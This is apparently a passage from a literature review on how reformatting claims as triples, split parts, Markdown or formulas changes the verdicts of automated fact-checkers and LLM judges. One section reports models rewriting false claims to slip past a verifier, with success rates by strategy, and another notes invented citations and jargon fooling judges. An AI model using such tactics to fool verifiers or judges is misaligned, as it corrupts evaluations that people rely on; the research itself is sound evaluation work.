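One of their examples shows that a verdict can change even when the rewrite is roughly faithful. The model Mistral-7B rejected a triple that placed pistachios in the plant family Theophrastaceae. It then accepted the sentence "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree." Pistachios belong to the cashew family, so the verdict on the sentence was wrong. (Sentences did not always lead to worse verdicts, and on some of the datasets they did better than triples.)

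*FactEval* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) applied 17 kinds of small changes to words and characters in claims from FEVER, a large dataset for testing fact-checkers, and found that language models were brittle to them. A typo usually preserves a claim's meaning, but replacing a word may change it, so each kind of edit needs to be checked for changes in meaning before a changed verdict counts as an error.

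Cen (2026) argues in *AtomEval* that researchers often skip this check when they use language models to write adversarial claims, which are rewrites intended to fool a verifier. In one example, the original claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, but the evidence gave 2007. A model's rewrite changed the date to 2007 and added a rumour that filming took place in 2005. If a verifier stopped rejecting the claim, a standard test would record a successful attack, even though the verifier would have responded at least partly to the corrected date.

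Cen had models produce 420 rewrites of 100 false FEVER claims, and human annotators judged 217 of the rewrites invalid, just over half. AtomEval automates this judgement by breaking the original and the rewrite into subjects, relations, objects and modifiers, then checking for missing facts, contradictions and additions.

In a larger experiment, models rewrote 400 false claims to get them past a verifier, a fact-checking model built on Llama 3. Removing corrupted rewrites lowered the success rate for every combination of model and strategy. For example, when the models varied the style of the claims, the success rate fell from 56% to 34% for Mistral-7B and from 8% to 6% for GPT-4. Many of the remaining rewrites still got past the verifier.

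Some altered claims probably got through the filter. In the human-labelled sample, AtomEval missed about 17% of the rewrites that distorted a core fact and 39% of those that contradicted themselves. The strategy with the highest success rate after filtering, 52%, was leaving information out, which is one of the easiest ways to change a claim. Cen's standard is also looser than strict equivalence. In his example of a valid rewrite, "insider reports have indicated" that the film dates from 2010. Read literally, this is a claim about what reports indicated, so it could be true even though the film came out in 2007.

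These models were trying to deceive a verifier, so neutral reformatting should corrupt fewer claims. Ieng and colleagues' 8% is a better estimate of how many claims an ordinary, carelessly worded request might corrupt.

### Splitting a claim into parts

The most widely used rewrite in automated fact-checking is decomposition, which splits a claim into shorter claims. The verifier usually checks each one separately, often with its own evidence, rather than all of them together as a bullet list. Studies of decomposition therefore can't isolate the effect of format, because they also change the claim and often the evidence.

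Kekatos and colleagues found no work that states when splitting a claim preserves its truth. In principle, two conditions are enough:

1. Each part follows from the original claim.
2. The original claim follows from all the parts together.

The first condition ensures that a true claim has no false parts, and the second ensures that a false claim has at least one false part. Splitting "Marie Curie won the chemistry prize because she had won the physics prize" into one statement about each prize meets the first condition but not the second, because both parts are true although the claim is false. These conditions are difficult to check for ordinary sentences.

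There is often more than one reasonable way to split a sentence into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. ChatGPT produced more claims than the humans for 48 of those sentences and fewer for 18.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared FActScore, which breaks text into the smallest possible facts, with VeriScore, which keeps only statements that someone could check. Given a passage about a Russian fighter jet, FActScore produced vague parts such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations." VeriScore left out the factors. In cases where splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, Hu and colleagues found four kinds of error: missing context, including logical links; ambiguity; needless fragments; and changed meaning.

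Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, try to avoid losing relations such as cause, time, comparison and negation when the model splits a claim. The model must identify these relations before splitting the claim and preserve them in the parts.

### Restoring the context

Splitting "Marie Curie was the sole winner of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" might produce the part "She was the sole winner." Nobody can check that part without knowing who "she" is and which prize is meant. If the verifier retrieved a page about the 1911 chemistry prize, which Curie won alone, it might find support for the part. Many systems therefore rewrite each part so that it makes sense alone.

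Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, measured how restoring missing context affects verdicts on short biographies written by 12 language models. A small Llama-based verifier compared each part of a biography with Wikipedia before and after the context was restored. The verdict changed for 19% of parts, mostly from false to true, and about half of the false-to-true changes involved replacing a pronoun. For example, the verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same statement about Susan Sarandon.

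Restoring a claim's missing context sometimes exposed an error in it. The verifier accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but correctly rejected a version that identified her as the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and the school as Wesleyan University.

But the added context can be wrong. In one case, the original part was that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera "began his wrestling career". The rewriting model added another wrestler's real name, and the verifier rejected a statement it had previously accepted. To prevent this, Wanner and colleagues show the verifier both versions and ask it to judge only the original part, using the longer version as background. In this example, that restored the correct verdict.

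The choice of method had a large effect on how many parts the verifier supported. With plain splitting, it supported 33% on average. With the same biographies and verifier, the figure was 62% when Wanner and colleagues restored the context of each sentence before splitting it and also gave the verifier that sentence as background. Some of the increase came from repeated facts, but removing duplicates lowered the figure only to 59%. The study didn't measure whether the scores came closer to human judgements, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

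### Checking the parts

Splitting a claim can help a verifier find better evidence. *QuanTemp* (2024), a study of claims involving numbers, turned each claim into questions about its different aspects. This improved verdicts, especially for claims that the evidence partly supported and partly contradicted. The study attributes the gain to better retrieval. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped only when each part had evidence matched to it. When every part had the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting did not improve results on two of the datasets and could make them worse.

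Verifiers also differ in how much they handle best at once. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured the size of a part by its "atomicity", defined as

> atomicity = log₂(number of separate facts)

With retrieved evidence, a version of Llama 3 was most confident about parts containing one fact (atomicity 0), while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about parts containing four (atomicity 2).

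They then trained a program to keep splitting a claim as long as this made the verifier more confident, measured as the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". For claims from Perplexity's AI system that contained two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points. For ChatGPT claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, the program made the verifier more confident than any of the four older methods did, but accuracy was only 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the others. A verifier's confidence is therefore an unreliable guide to how finely to split a claim.

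Whether splitting improves the final verdict depends on the verifier and the text. Hu and colleagues tested three splitting methods on WICE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, and FELM, which contains longer answers by ChatGPT. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would score 50%.

| Verifier | Texts | Checked whole | Split by three methods |
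|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Wikipedia claims | 54.8% | 52.2–56.9% |
| MiniCheck | Wikipedia claims | 80.0% | 71.1–76.8% |
| MiniCheck | ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 56.3–59.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 57.9–67.3% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting claims generally helps weak verifiers and tends to harm strong ones, though their results show the harm more clearly. MiniCheck lost 3 to 9 points on short claims that it had handled well, whereas AlignScore gained at most 2 and stayed close to chance. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest verifier on the longer answers, gained 2 points with one method and lost 7 with another.

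Poor splitting caused much of that larger loss. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for errors in the parts and used its comments to revise them. GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with FActScore's parts then rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly higher than when it checked the answers whole.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of the same name, had already found that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's performance, at two to four times the cost. All these verifiers are small or out of date. If the pattern has held, today's best models would gain even less from splitting short claims, though splitting would still show which part of a claim is wrong.

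### Combining the verdicts

The last step is to combine the verdicts on the parts into one. A common rule accepts a claim only if the verifier accepts every part. This rule is logically correct if the two conditions for splitting hold, but it compounds the verifier's mistakes.

Suppose a true claim has five true parts, and the verifier accepts each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts all five is

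> 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The verifier would reject 23% of true claims of this kind, even though it is wrong about only 5% of the parts. The chance of accepting a true claim falls quickly as the number of parts grows:

| True parts | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 18 | 40% |

If errors were independent, the verifier would need to judge 99% of the parts correctly to accept 95% of true five-part claims. Real errors aren't fully independent, since one missing document could affect several parts. With 95% accuracy on each part, all five would pass 95% of the time if the errors always occurred together, and 75% of the time if they never overlapped.

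If a split claim passes only when every part passes, a false claim rarely gets through. For example, if one of five parts is false, and the verifier accepts false parts 5% of the time and true parts 95% of the time, the whole claim has about a 4% chance of passing (0.05 × 0.95⁴). Splitting therefore makes the verifier stricter on the whole claim, even though its accuracy on individual parts hasn't changed.

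Results from Magomere and colleagues fit this calculation. Using the all-parts rule and the same verifier, they compared ways of splitting multi-sentence ChatGPT passages. FActScore produced 17.6 parts per passage and reached a balanced accuracy of 61.6%, while their own method produced 4.3 parts and reached 81.6%. The parts also differed in quality, so compounding errors may explain only some of the gap.

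FActScore instead reports the percentage of parts that pass, which isn't a verdict on the whole claim. If the false claim about the sole winner were split into two true parts and one false one, it would score 67%, and splitting the true parts further would raise the score.

Hu and colleagues instead take the harmonic mean of the scores, an average that gives extra weight to low values, and accept a claim if the result is above 0.5. Under this rule, splitting the true content more finely can change the verdict. Suppose four parts score 0.95 and a false one scores 0.10. The harmonic mean is 0.35, so the verifier rejects the claim. If the true content were split into nine parts, each still scoring 0.95, the mean would be 0.51 and the verifier would accept the claim.

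No such rule can detect a false claim whose parts are all true. For example, "Marie Curie was the sole winner of a Nobel Prize in Physics" could be split into "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie was the sole winner of a Nobel Prize." Both parts are true, because she shared the 1903 physics prize and won the 1911 chemistry prize alone, but the original claim is false.

Dey and Collomosse (2026) call this kind of mistake patchwork aggregation in *The Warrant Gap*. They studied a rigid form of splitting in which a model sorts a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence for each. This is close to turning the claim into a table with fixed columns. On FEVER, this splitting reduced Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%.

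Their remedy is to check the evidence again against the full claim before giving a verdict. This raised Gemma's accuracy on FEVER to 78.7%. It also recovered 53% of the accuracy lost across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the fixed categories had reduced accuracy.

Splitting the same claims into ordinary short statements reduced accuracy much less than the fixed categories did. Gemma scored 93.3% on FEVER with short statements, better than when it checked the claims whole, and Qwen3-4B lost only 1 point. The fixed categories seem to have caused most of the drop in accuracy on these short claims, many of which contain only one fact. But flexible splitting isn't always safer. On a dataset of more complex claims, Qwen3-4B scored 66.5% with short statements, compared with 71.1% with the fixed categories and 71.8% with the whole claim.

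### Checking that two versions are equivalent

Rewrites for a format test must meet a stricter standard than most of those above. The safest way to produce them is to have a program fill in fixed patterns, called deterministic templates. For a triple about an award, the pattern might be "[person] received [award] in [year]". Because no language model writes the sentence, none can correct a false claim or add a detail from memory.

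A badly written template will spoil every claim that uses it, but a person can check each template once, which is practical if the data contain only a few kinds of relation. The Wikidata-based dataset that Ieng and colleagues used has 49 kinds, so someone could write and check all the templates in a day or two. Another of their datasets, a graph that a language model extracted from economic and political documents, has 17,175. Templates also work best when the original is already structured. They can't reliably turn free prose into triples, because prose has no fixed slots to copy from.

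One way to check whether rewriting a prose claim changed it is to convert the rewrite back to prose and compare the result with the original. If a sentence is turned into a triple and comes back without the year, the loss is easy to see. The model that converts it back must not have access to the original, but even then it may fill gaps from its training data. Given (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics), a model could easily add "in 1903", and the rewrite would pass the test although the triple had lost the date. False claims and invented names make better test material because a model can't restore their missing details this way.

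AtomEval extracts facts from both versions and compares them, which avoids the need to reproduce the original wording. But extraction is error-prone. When Cen had GPT-4 extract facts from complex claims, only 65% of the facts it extracted matched those of human annotators, and it found 68% of the facts they had listed. Another approach is to ask a model whether each version follows from the other, but its answer may also depend on format, which is the effect being tested.

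Some human checking is therefore necessary. Reviewers should see the two versions without the verifier's verdicts and say, for each version, whether it contains anything that doesn't follow from the other. If they are asked only whether the versions "mean the same", they can easily overlook a missing "may".

Careful reviewers will still sometimes disagree. Magomere and colleagues had three annotators assess the parts of 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced the parts. All three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on whether they were judging clarity, completeness or another quality. A test should exclude pairs on which reviewers disagree, or report them separately.

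The review should include claims on which the verdict stayed the same. Reviewing only changed verdicts will remove false alarms but miss cases where the rewrite changed the correct verdict and the verifier still gave the same one. Reviewing more of the claims that contain negations, hedges, dates or words like "only" also makes sense, since a random sample may include few of them.

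## Do judges favour the same answer when it is set out in lists and Markdown?

Markdown marks headings, lists and bold text with ordinary characters such as `#` and `*`. Chatbots often write in it, and their websites display the marks as formatting, but a judge usually gets the raw marks. Turning prose into Markdown can leave nearly every word in place, so a judge that assesses only content should give both versions the same verdict.

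### The same answer in Markdown and prose

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this with 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one answer in Markdown and another with the same content in plain prose. Five judges compared the two and could answer A, B or "tie". Soumik counts a tie as the right verdict and summarizes the results in a signed bias score:

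> b = share of comparisons that Markdown wins − share that prose wins

The score runs from −1 to +1, and a judge that always called a tie would get 0. A score of +0.76 could mean that Markdown won 88% of comparisons and prose 12%, or that Markdown won 76% and the rest were ties.

| Judge | All topics | Factual questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
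| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

Four of the five judges clearly favoured Markdown. Claude chose it every time on factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. GPT-4o preferred Markdown on some topics and prose on others, so its overall score is close to zero. Each topic score comes from only 20 comparisons, and newer models have since replaced all five judges.

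These scores are lower than those in the first version of the study, where the Markdown answer always came first. Each original score therefore combined the judge's preference for Markdown, s, with its preference for whichever answer comes first, p, giving s + p. Soumik later repeated every comparison with the prose first, which gives s − p, and averaged the two scores to get s.

The judges showed almost no preference for the first answer when both answers were identical (0.04 at most). Identical answers are easy to recognize as a tie, though, so a judge may still favour the first answer when the two look different.

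### Do people share the preference?

A judge that prefers Markdown may not be making a mistake if Markdown makes the answer easier to read. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

This comparison is too small to settle much. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce, and one of them, Soumik, knew what the study was testing. The 57% has a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points, so Llama's figure is barely outside it. The judges' figures may also be too high. Llama's choices on these 30 pairs give a score of +0.70, well above its balanced score of +0.40, so the judges may have seen these pairs only with Markdown first.

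Even a gap as large as the one between 57% and 97% doesn't prove that a judge is wrong about any particular pair. If 57% of readers preferred the Markdown version of every answer, a judge that predicted the majority's choice would pick Markdown every time. But its choices wouldn't show how weak the preference was. Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers, one in Markdown and the other in prose. Readers would pick the first chatbot 57% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick it nearly every time. A ranking based on the judge's choices would then present readers' slight preference for Markdown as a large gap in quality.

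A far larger set of human choices comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models and estimated how an answer's chances of winning varied with its formatting, after allowing for which models wrote the two answers. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

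| Feature | Considered alone | Allowing for other formatting | Allowing for length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

A 19% rise in the odds would raise an even chance of winning to about 54%, and an 11% rise to about 53%. The estimates shrink across the table because long answers tend to have more bold text, headings and lists. After allowing for length and language, the estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero.

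The link between formatting and winning also depends on the length of the conversation and the kind of task. More bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. Bold text was associated with winning in most kinds of task, including summaries and advice, but there was no clear link in translation.

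Well-formatted answers won more of these votes, but formatting may not be the reason. The two answers in each vote came from different models and differed in content. A model that gives better answers may also format them more, and the models that used the most formatting did tend to have higher ratings. Controlling for the model accounts for its average quality but not for differences between its individual answers. A model might use more headings on subjects where its answers are better. Soumik's experiment kept the content fixed, so despite having so few questions, it is stronger evidence of how formatting affects judges than the votes are of how it affects people.

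Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether removing the effect of formatting made the ranking of models a better guide to ability. If formatting merely misled voters, removing its effect should have improved the ranking. But the ranking's correlation with a broad index of model capabilities was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.70 after it, and the differences on six narrower benchmarks were also too uncertain to show a change in either direction. So the votes don't show whether people reward formatting for its own sake or as part of a better answer.

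### Format or length?

A length effect can easily be mistaken for a format effect, because rewriting prose as a list may change its length by adding headings and labels or removing connecting words. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely judges' choices follow length in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models summarized 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average.

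Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth of the length of its article. The average gap in length fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time. The rewriting could also have changed the quality of the summaries, so length may not explain the whole drop in the win rate. Still, a format test in which one version is 14 words longer could be measuring something other than format.

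Length alone is unlikely to explain the preference for Markdown that Soumik found. In a separate test, the same judges compared short answers with padded versions that were nearly three times as long on average but added no facts. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
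| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude slightly preferred shorter answers, so extra length can't explain its preference for Markdown. Both Gemini judges preferred Markdown more strongly than they preferred an answer padded to almost three times its original length. Length could explain more of Llama's preference for Markdown, which is about as strong as its preference for padded answers.

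The preference may also depend on how much text there is to format, as Ballı's tests of single bullets suggested.

### Better agreement without less bias

Soumik also tried several ways of making judges more reliable. In one, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. In another, the combined strategy, the judge also gave scores for five criteria and a verdict with the answers in each order. If the two verdicts disagreed, Soumik recorded a tie.

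To see whether these strategies helped, Soumik compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a standard test of chatbots. He measured the preference for Markdown separately, using the pairs with the same content. For two of the judges, the results were:

| Strategy | Claude: agreement with people | Claude: preference for Markdown | Gemini Pro: agreement with people | Gemini Pro: preference for Markdown |
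|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 58.0% | +0.68 | 66.0% | +0.76 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.2% | +0.49 | 66.2% | +0.60 |
| Combined strategy | 69.5% | +0.73 | 65.5% | +0.74 |

The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with people the most, but it also slightly increased Claude's preference for Markdown. Step-by-step reasoning reduced that preference in both judges but barely changed Gemini Pro's agreement with people. The two measures can diverge because the MT-Bench answers differ in content, so a judge can get better at assessing content and still favour Markdown when the content is equal.

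The combined strategy raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest of any judge. Much of that gain may come from the rule about ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while Flash called only 4% ties with the simple prompt and 16% with the combined strategy. Asking Flash twice and recording a tie when its two answers differed, with no other change to the prompt, raised its agreement to 68.2%.

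The same rule can reduce accuracy when one answer is clearly better. On LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, the combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, while step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%. The evidence therefore favours reasoning over the combined strategy as a remedy for format dependence, though a score of +0.49 is still a strong preference for Markdown.

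### Changing the wording instead of the layout

Some research on "style" concerns wording rather than layout. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas from scientific papers, most of them written by the model DeepSeek-V3. Some versions were longer, more confident or more visionary, or put more stress on novelty or practical uses. Others deliberately changed the substance by removing support, adding a flaw or adding useful detail. None was specifically a list or Markdown version, so the experiment can't show how judges respond to those formats.

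The judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues then calculated a Style Bias Index, which comes down to

> SBI = average of |score of restyled version − score of paraphrase|

The index averaged 0.57 points across four general-purpose judges. It was 1.19 points for clarity and 0.70 for feasibility. A change in the clarity score may be justified, but the feasibility result is harder to defend, because a confident description doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out.

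The index probably overstates the effect of style. It ignores whether each difference is positive or negative, so random variation in the scores adds to the total instead of cancelling out. Some rewrites also changed the content. Human reviewers found that about 93% of the sampled versions preserved the substance of the idea and that about 90% seemed equal in quality.

Even modest changes in scores can affect which ideas a judge picks from a long list. Changing the style altered 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30. If an organization funded the top 30, about five of its choices would depend on how the ideas were worded.

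A judge can also have a low index because it gives everything much the same score. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had an index of only 0.08 when it also received background literature from the field. But in the comparisons designed to test whether judges recognise substance, it never scored the stronger version of an idea above the weaker one.

Prompting the four general-purpose judges to consider the influence of style didn't help; their average index rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.58. Ji and colleagues had more success with a separate model that identified each idea's style and gave the judge instructions on how to allow for it. This reduced the index only to 0.50, but the judges picked out the stronger version 76% of the time, up from 50%.

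### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges differ from older ones in ways that could affect how they respond to format. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two language models from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

After subtracting noise, they found that swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges, compared with 21 and 37 for the older two. The new judges also penalized padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. But they reacted at least as strongly as the older judges to emotional language and invented citations. The tests didn't cover the answers' layout, and these mixed results make it unsafe to assume that a preference for Markdown has disappeared along with the preference for the first answer.

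Lukassen and colleagues did change the layout of the request for another kind of judge, typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When they put the question and the two answers in separate fields instead of one block of text, between 1% and 10% of verdicts changed, depending on the model.

Noise could explain the highest figure, because that model also changed about 10% of its verdicts when it judged one set of comparisons a second time. Noise can't explain the result for Kev 4B, which changed 7% of its verdicts between layouts but repeated all of them on identical input. Even Kev's result shows only an effect of the request's layout, because the formatting of the two answers stayed the same.

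Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of answer formatting on newer models in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. Their judges compared a correct solution to a mathematics problem, written in plain text, with an incorrect one that had typeset equations, labels and a heading for each step. Across 500 problems, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%.

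Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did when both solutions were in plain text, so we can't tell how many of the errors were due to formatting. At most, formatting led Claude to the wrong solution in 2.4% of cases and Gemma in 8.8%, since those are their total error rates. Invented citations and academic jargon seemed far more persuasive. When Yin and colleagues added them to wrong answers on a different set of questions, Claude's accuracy was 78.8% and Gemma's was 51.0%.

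### Would a true-or-false verdict change?

A preference for Markdown does not show that putting a claim in a list would make a fact-checker more likely to call it true. A judge that favoured Markdown only to break ties between equally correct answers would choose it in all of Soumik's comparisons and score +1.00, even though format never affected its judgements of correctness. Comparing answers with the same content shows which format a judge prefers, but not how much weight it gives that preference.

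The results from Yin and colleagues suggest that judges give formatting little weight when one answer contains a mathematical error that they can find. They could give it more when they can't easily tell which answer is right, as is often the case for a fact-checker working without evidence. Neither experiment tested that situation or asked a verifier whether a single claim was true, first as prose and then as a list.

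Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of single verdicts in *Judge Reliability Harness*. They changed only the layout of a text, by adding or removing blank lines, inserting extra spaces or indenting lines. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then assessed the texts one at a time. They gave mainly yes-or-no verdicts on two sets of chatbot answers about safety, and scores from 1 to 6 on a set of student essays. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the expected ones, averaged over the four judges.

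| Texts | Layout changed | Paraphrased | Repeated unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS (risks to public safety) | 72.5–82.5% | 57.5% | 83.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful content) | 50.0–61.7% | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 35.0–52.5% | 60.0% | 37.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does, but in the FORTRESS results paraphrasing disrupted them more than any change in layout. On the student essays, judges matched the expected scores less often after a change in layout than after a paraphrase. However, they matched them only 37.5% of the time when nothing had changed, so layout can't explain the low agreement.

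The best evidence that layout could affect a yes-or-no verdict comes from HarmBench, where judges did 7 to 18 percentage points worse on texts with a changed layout than on unchanged ones. This evidence is still weak, because the judges' scores on the unchanged texts ranged from 38% to 85% and most tests used only about ten texts. A judge that is right 60% of the time in the long run could easily get anywhere from three to nine out of ten right.

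## Is a claim judged differently as a triple, a logical formula or code?

Markdown usually leaves the sentences of an answer intact. A triple, a logical formula or code replaces the sentence with another notation, which a verifier has to interpret before it can judge the claim.

Few studies test this directly. Some related studies ask models to solve problems rather than judge claims. Others use rules of logic to rewrite a text, but both versions are in English. The main study on code asks judges whether programs work rather than whether factual claims are true.

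### How verifiers judge triples

The benchmark in *Beyond Questions* prompts language models to list everything they know about a subject as triples. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, then checks each triple directly rather than a sentence version of it.

Two control tests suggest that Gemma can read triples well. In one, it checked triples that a language model had extracted from Wikipedia and found support for 91.5% of them. In the other, each triple kept its subject and relation but took its object from a triple about something else, as if Marie Curie had received someone else's award. Gemma found support for only 2.2% of these. People also checked 100 triples against the passages, and Gemma's verdicts matched theirs 84% of the time. (The figure was 75% for another 100 triples, where the evidence was itself a list of triples.)

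These tests don't show whether Gemma would have given the same verdicts on sentences. The 8.5% of Wikipedia triples it didn't accept could include bad extractions, facts missing from the passages, and facts it would have accepted as sentences.

A prompt for judging triples may also set a different standard from a prompt for judging sentences. *GraphMERT* (2025), which describes a system for extracting medical knowledge graphs, requires a triple to be properly formed as well as supported by the source text. A fact-checker following that prompt should reject a malformed triple even if the text states the fact. If it accepted the same fact written as a sentence, the verdicts would differ because the prompts set different standards.

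*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) uses fixed rules to turn each triple into a sentence, for example by replacing the relation "hasAttribute" with "has". The verifier, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, then judges the sentence, not the triple. The rules can produce clumsy English, but they always treat the same relation the same way.

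### When a relation's name hides a fact

A triple's relation often has a short technical name, and a verifier that can't interpret the name may fail to use a fact it has learned. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem using simple logical formulas such as `Addictive(valium)`. The paper's system combines a logical reasoning program with a language model that judges whether such formulas are true.

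The model can judge a formula only if two conditions hold:

1. It knows something about the things the formula names.
2. It can tell what property or relation the formula attributes to them.

`Addictive(valium)` meets both conditions. `Addictive(compound7)` fails the first, because "compound7" doesn't identify a drug that could appear in the model's training data. A name such as "hasCADRisk" or "rxn_4521" can fail the second.

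Language models learn most facts from ordinary prose. Text about Valium often includes the word "addictive", so a formula containing that word resembles the training text. The term "hasCADRisk" rarely appears in text about heart disease, and "CAD" can mean coronary artery disease or computer-aided design. A model might therefore have learned that a drug raises the risk of coronary artery disease but fail to connect the formula to that fact.

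Wikidata is an extreme case because it encodes (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics) as (Q7186, P166, Q38104). A verifier that hasn't learned these codes can't interpret the triple, however many facts about Marie Curie it has learned.

An unfamiliar name should make a verifier unsure about a claim rather than lead it to judge the claim false. To detect this uncertainty, Allen and colleagues ask the model separately whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. If it can do neither, the system records a gap in the model's knowledge. A fact-checker that can answer only "true" or "false" cannot report such a gap and may guess.

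Allen and colleagues give examples that support this account, but they did not measure the effect. Their main experiment used questions paired with answers, so it didn't compare clear names with obscure ones. They also tested the system on an artificial medical knowledge base of 940 statements, with deliberate errors and mostly clear names such as "Nonaddictive" and "Analgesic". GPT-4o refuted all 25 statements that an opioid was non-addictive, and the system recorded only two gaps, so formula notation alone evidently did not stop GPT-4o from reaching verdicts.

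Rewriting a claim with undefined codes such as P166 removes information, so "not enough information" is a reasonable verdict. The verdict would depend on format if the prompt defined P166 as "award received" and the verifier still judged the triple differently from the sentence.

### Triple, sentence or both

A clean experiment would show a verifier the same facts as triples alone, as sentences alone and as both. Cui (2026), in *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, tested triples alone and both together, but not sentences alone. His system, GenVer, uses two steps to judge whether a triple is true. One model writes a sentence for the triple, and then a classifier reads the triple and the sentence together and returns a score from 0 to 1. The classifier uses BERT, an older language model that Cui trained on true and false triples, so it doesn't follow written instructions as today's verifiers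 do.

The true triples came from Freebase, a public knowledge base. Cui made false ones by randomly changing a relation or one of the things it linked. He trained the sentence writer on Wikipedia sentences that he selected with either a ranking rule fitted to 48 hand-labelled examples or a rule based on his own assumptions about good sentences.

| Kinds of relation in the data | Triple alone | With a sentence (fitted rule) | With a sentence (assumed rule) |
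|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.3% | 91.5% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 88.8% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 16 | 88.1% | 90.5% | 88.4% |
| Average | 87.7% | 90.3% | 87.3% |

Adding a sentence raised average accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with the fitted rule, with almost all of the gain coming from three of the four datasets. With the assumed rule, average accuracy fell slightly. The benefit therefore depended on which sentences the writer had learned from, not just on having the fact in prose.

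The sentences often didn't match the triples, which makes the gain hard to interpret. For a false triple linking the film *The Grudge* to Buenos Aires, the model wrote about a song by "Buenos Aires and Bryan Adams", and the classifier gave the triple a score of 0.9998. Many of the false triples were also easy to spot, such as one that listed a film release region for a person. Cui doesn't report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

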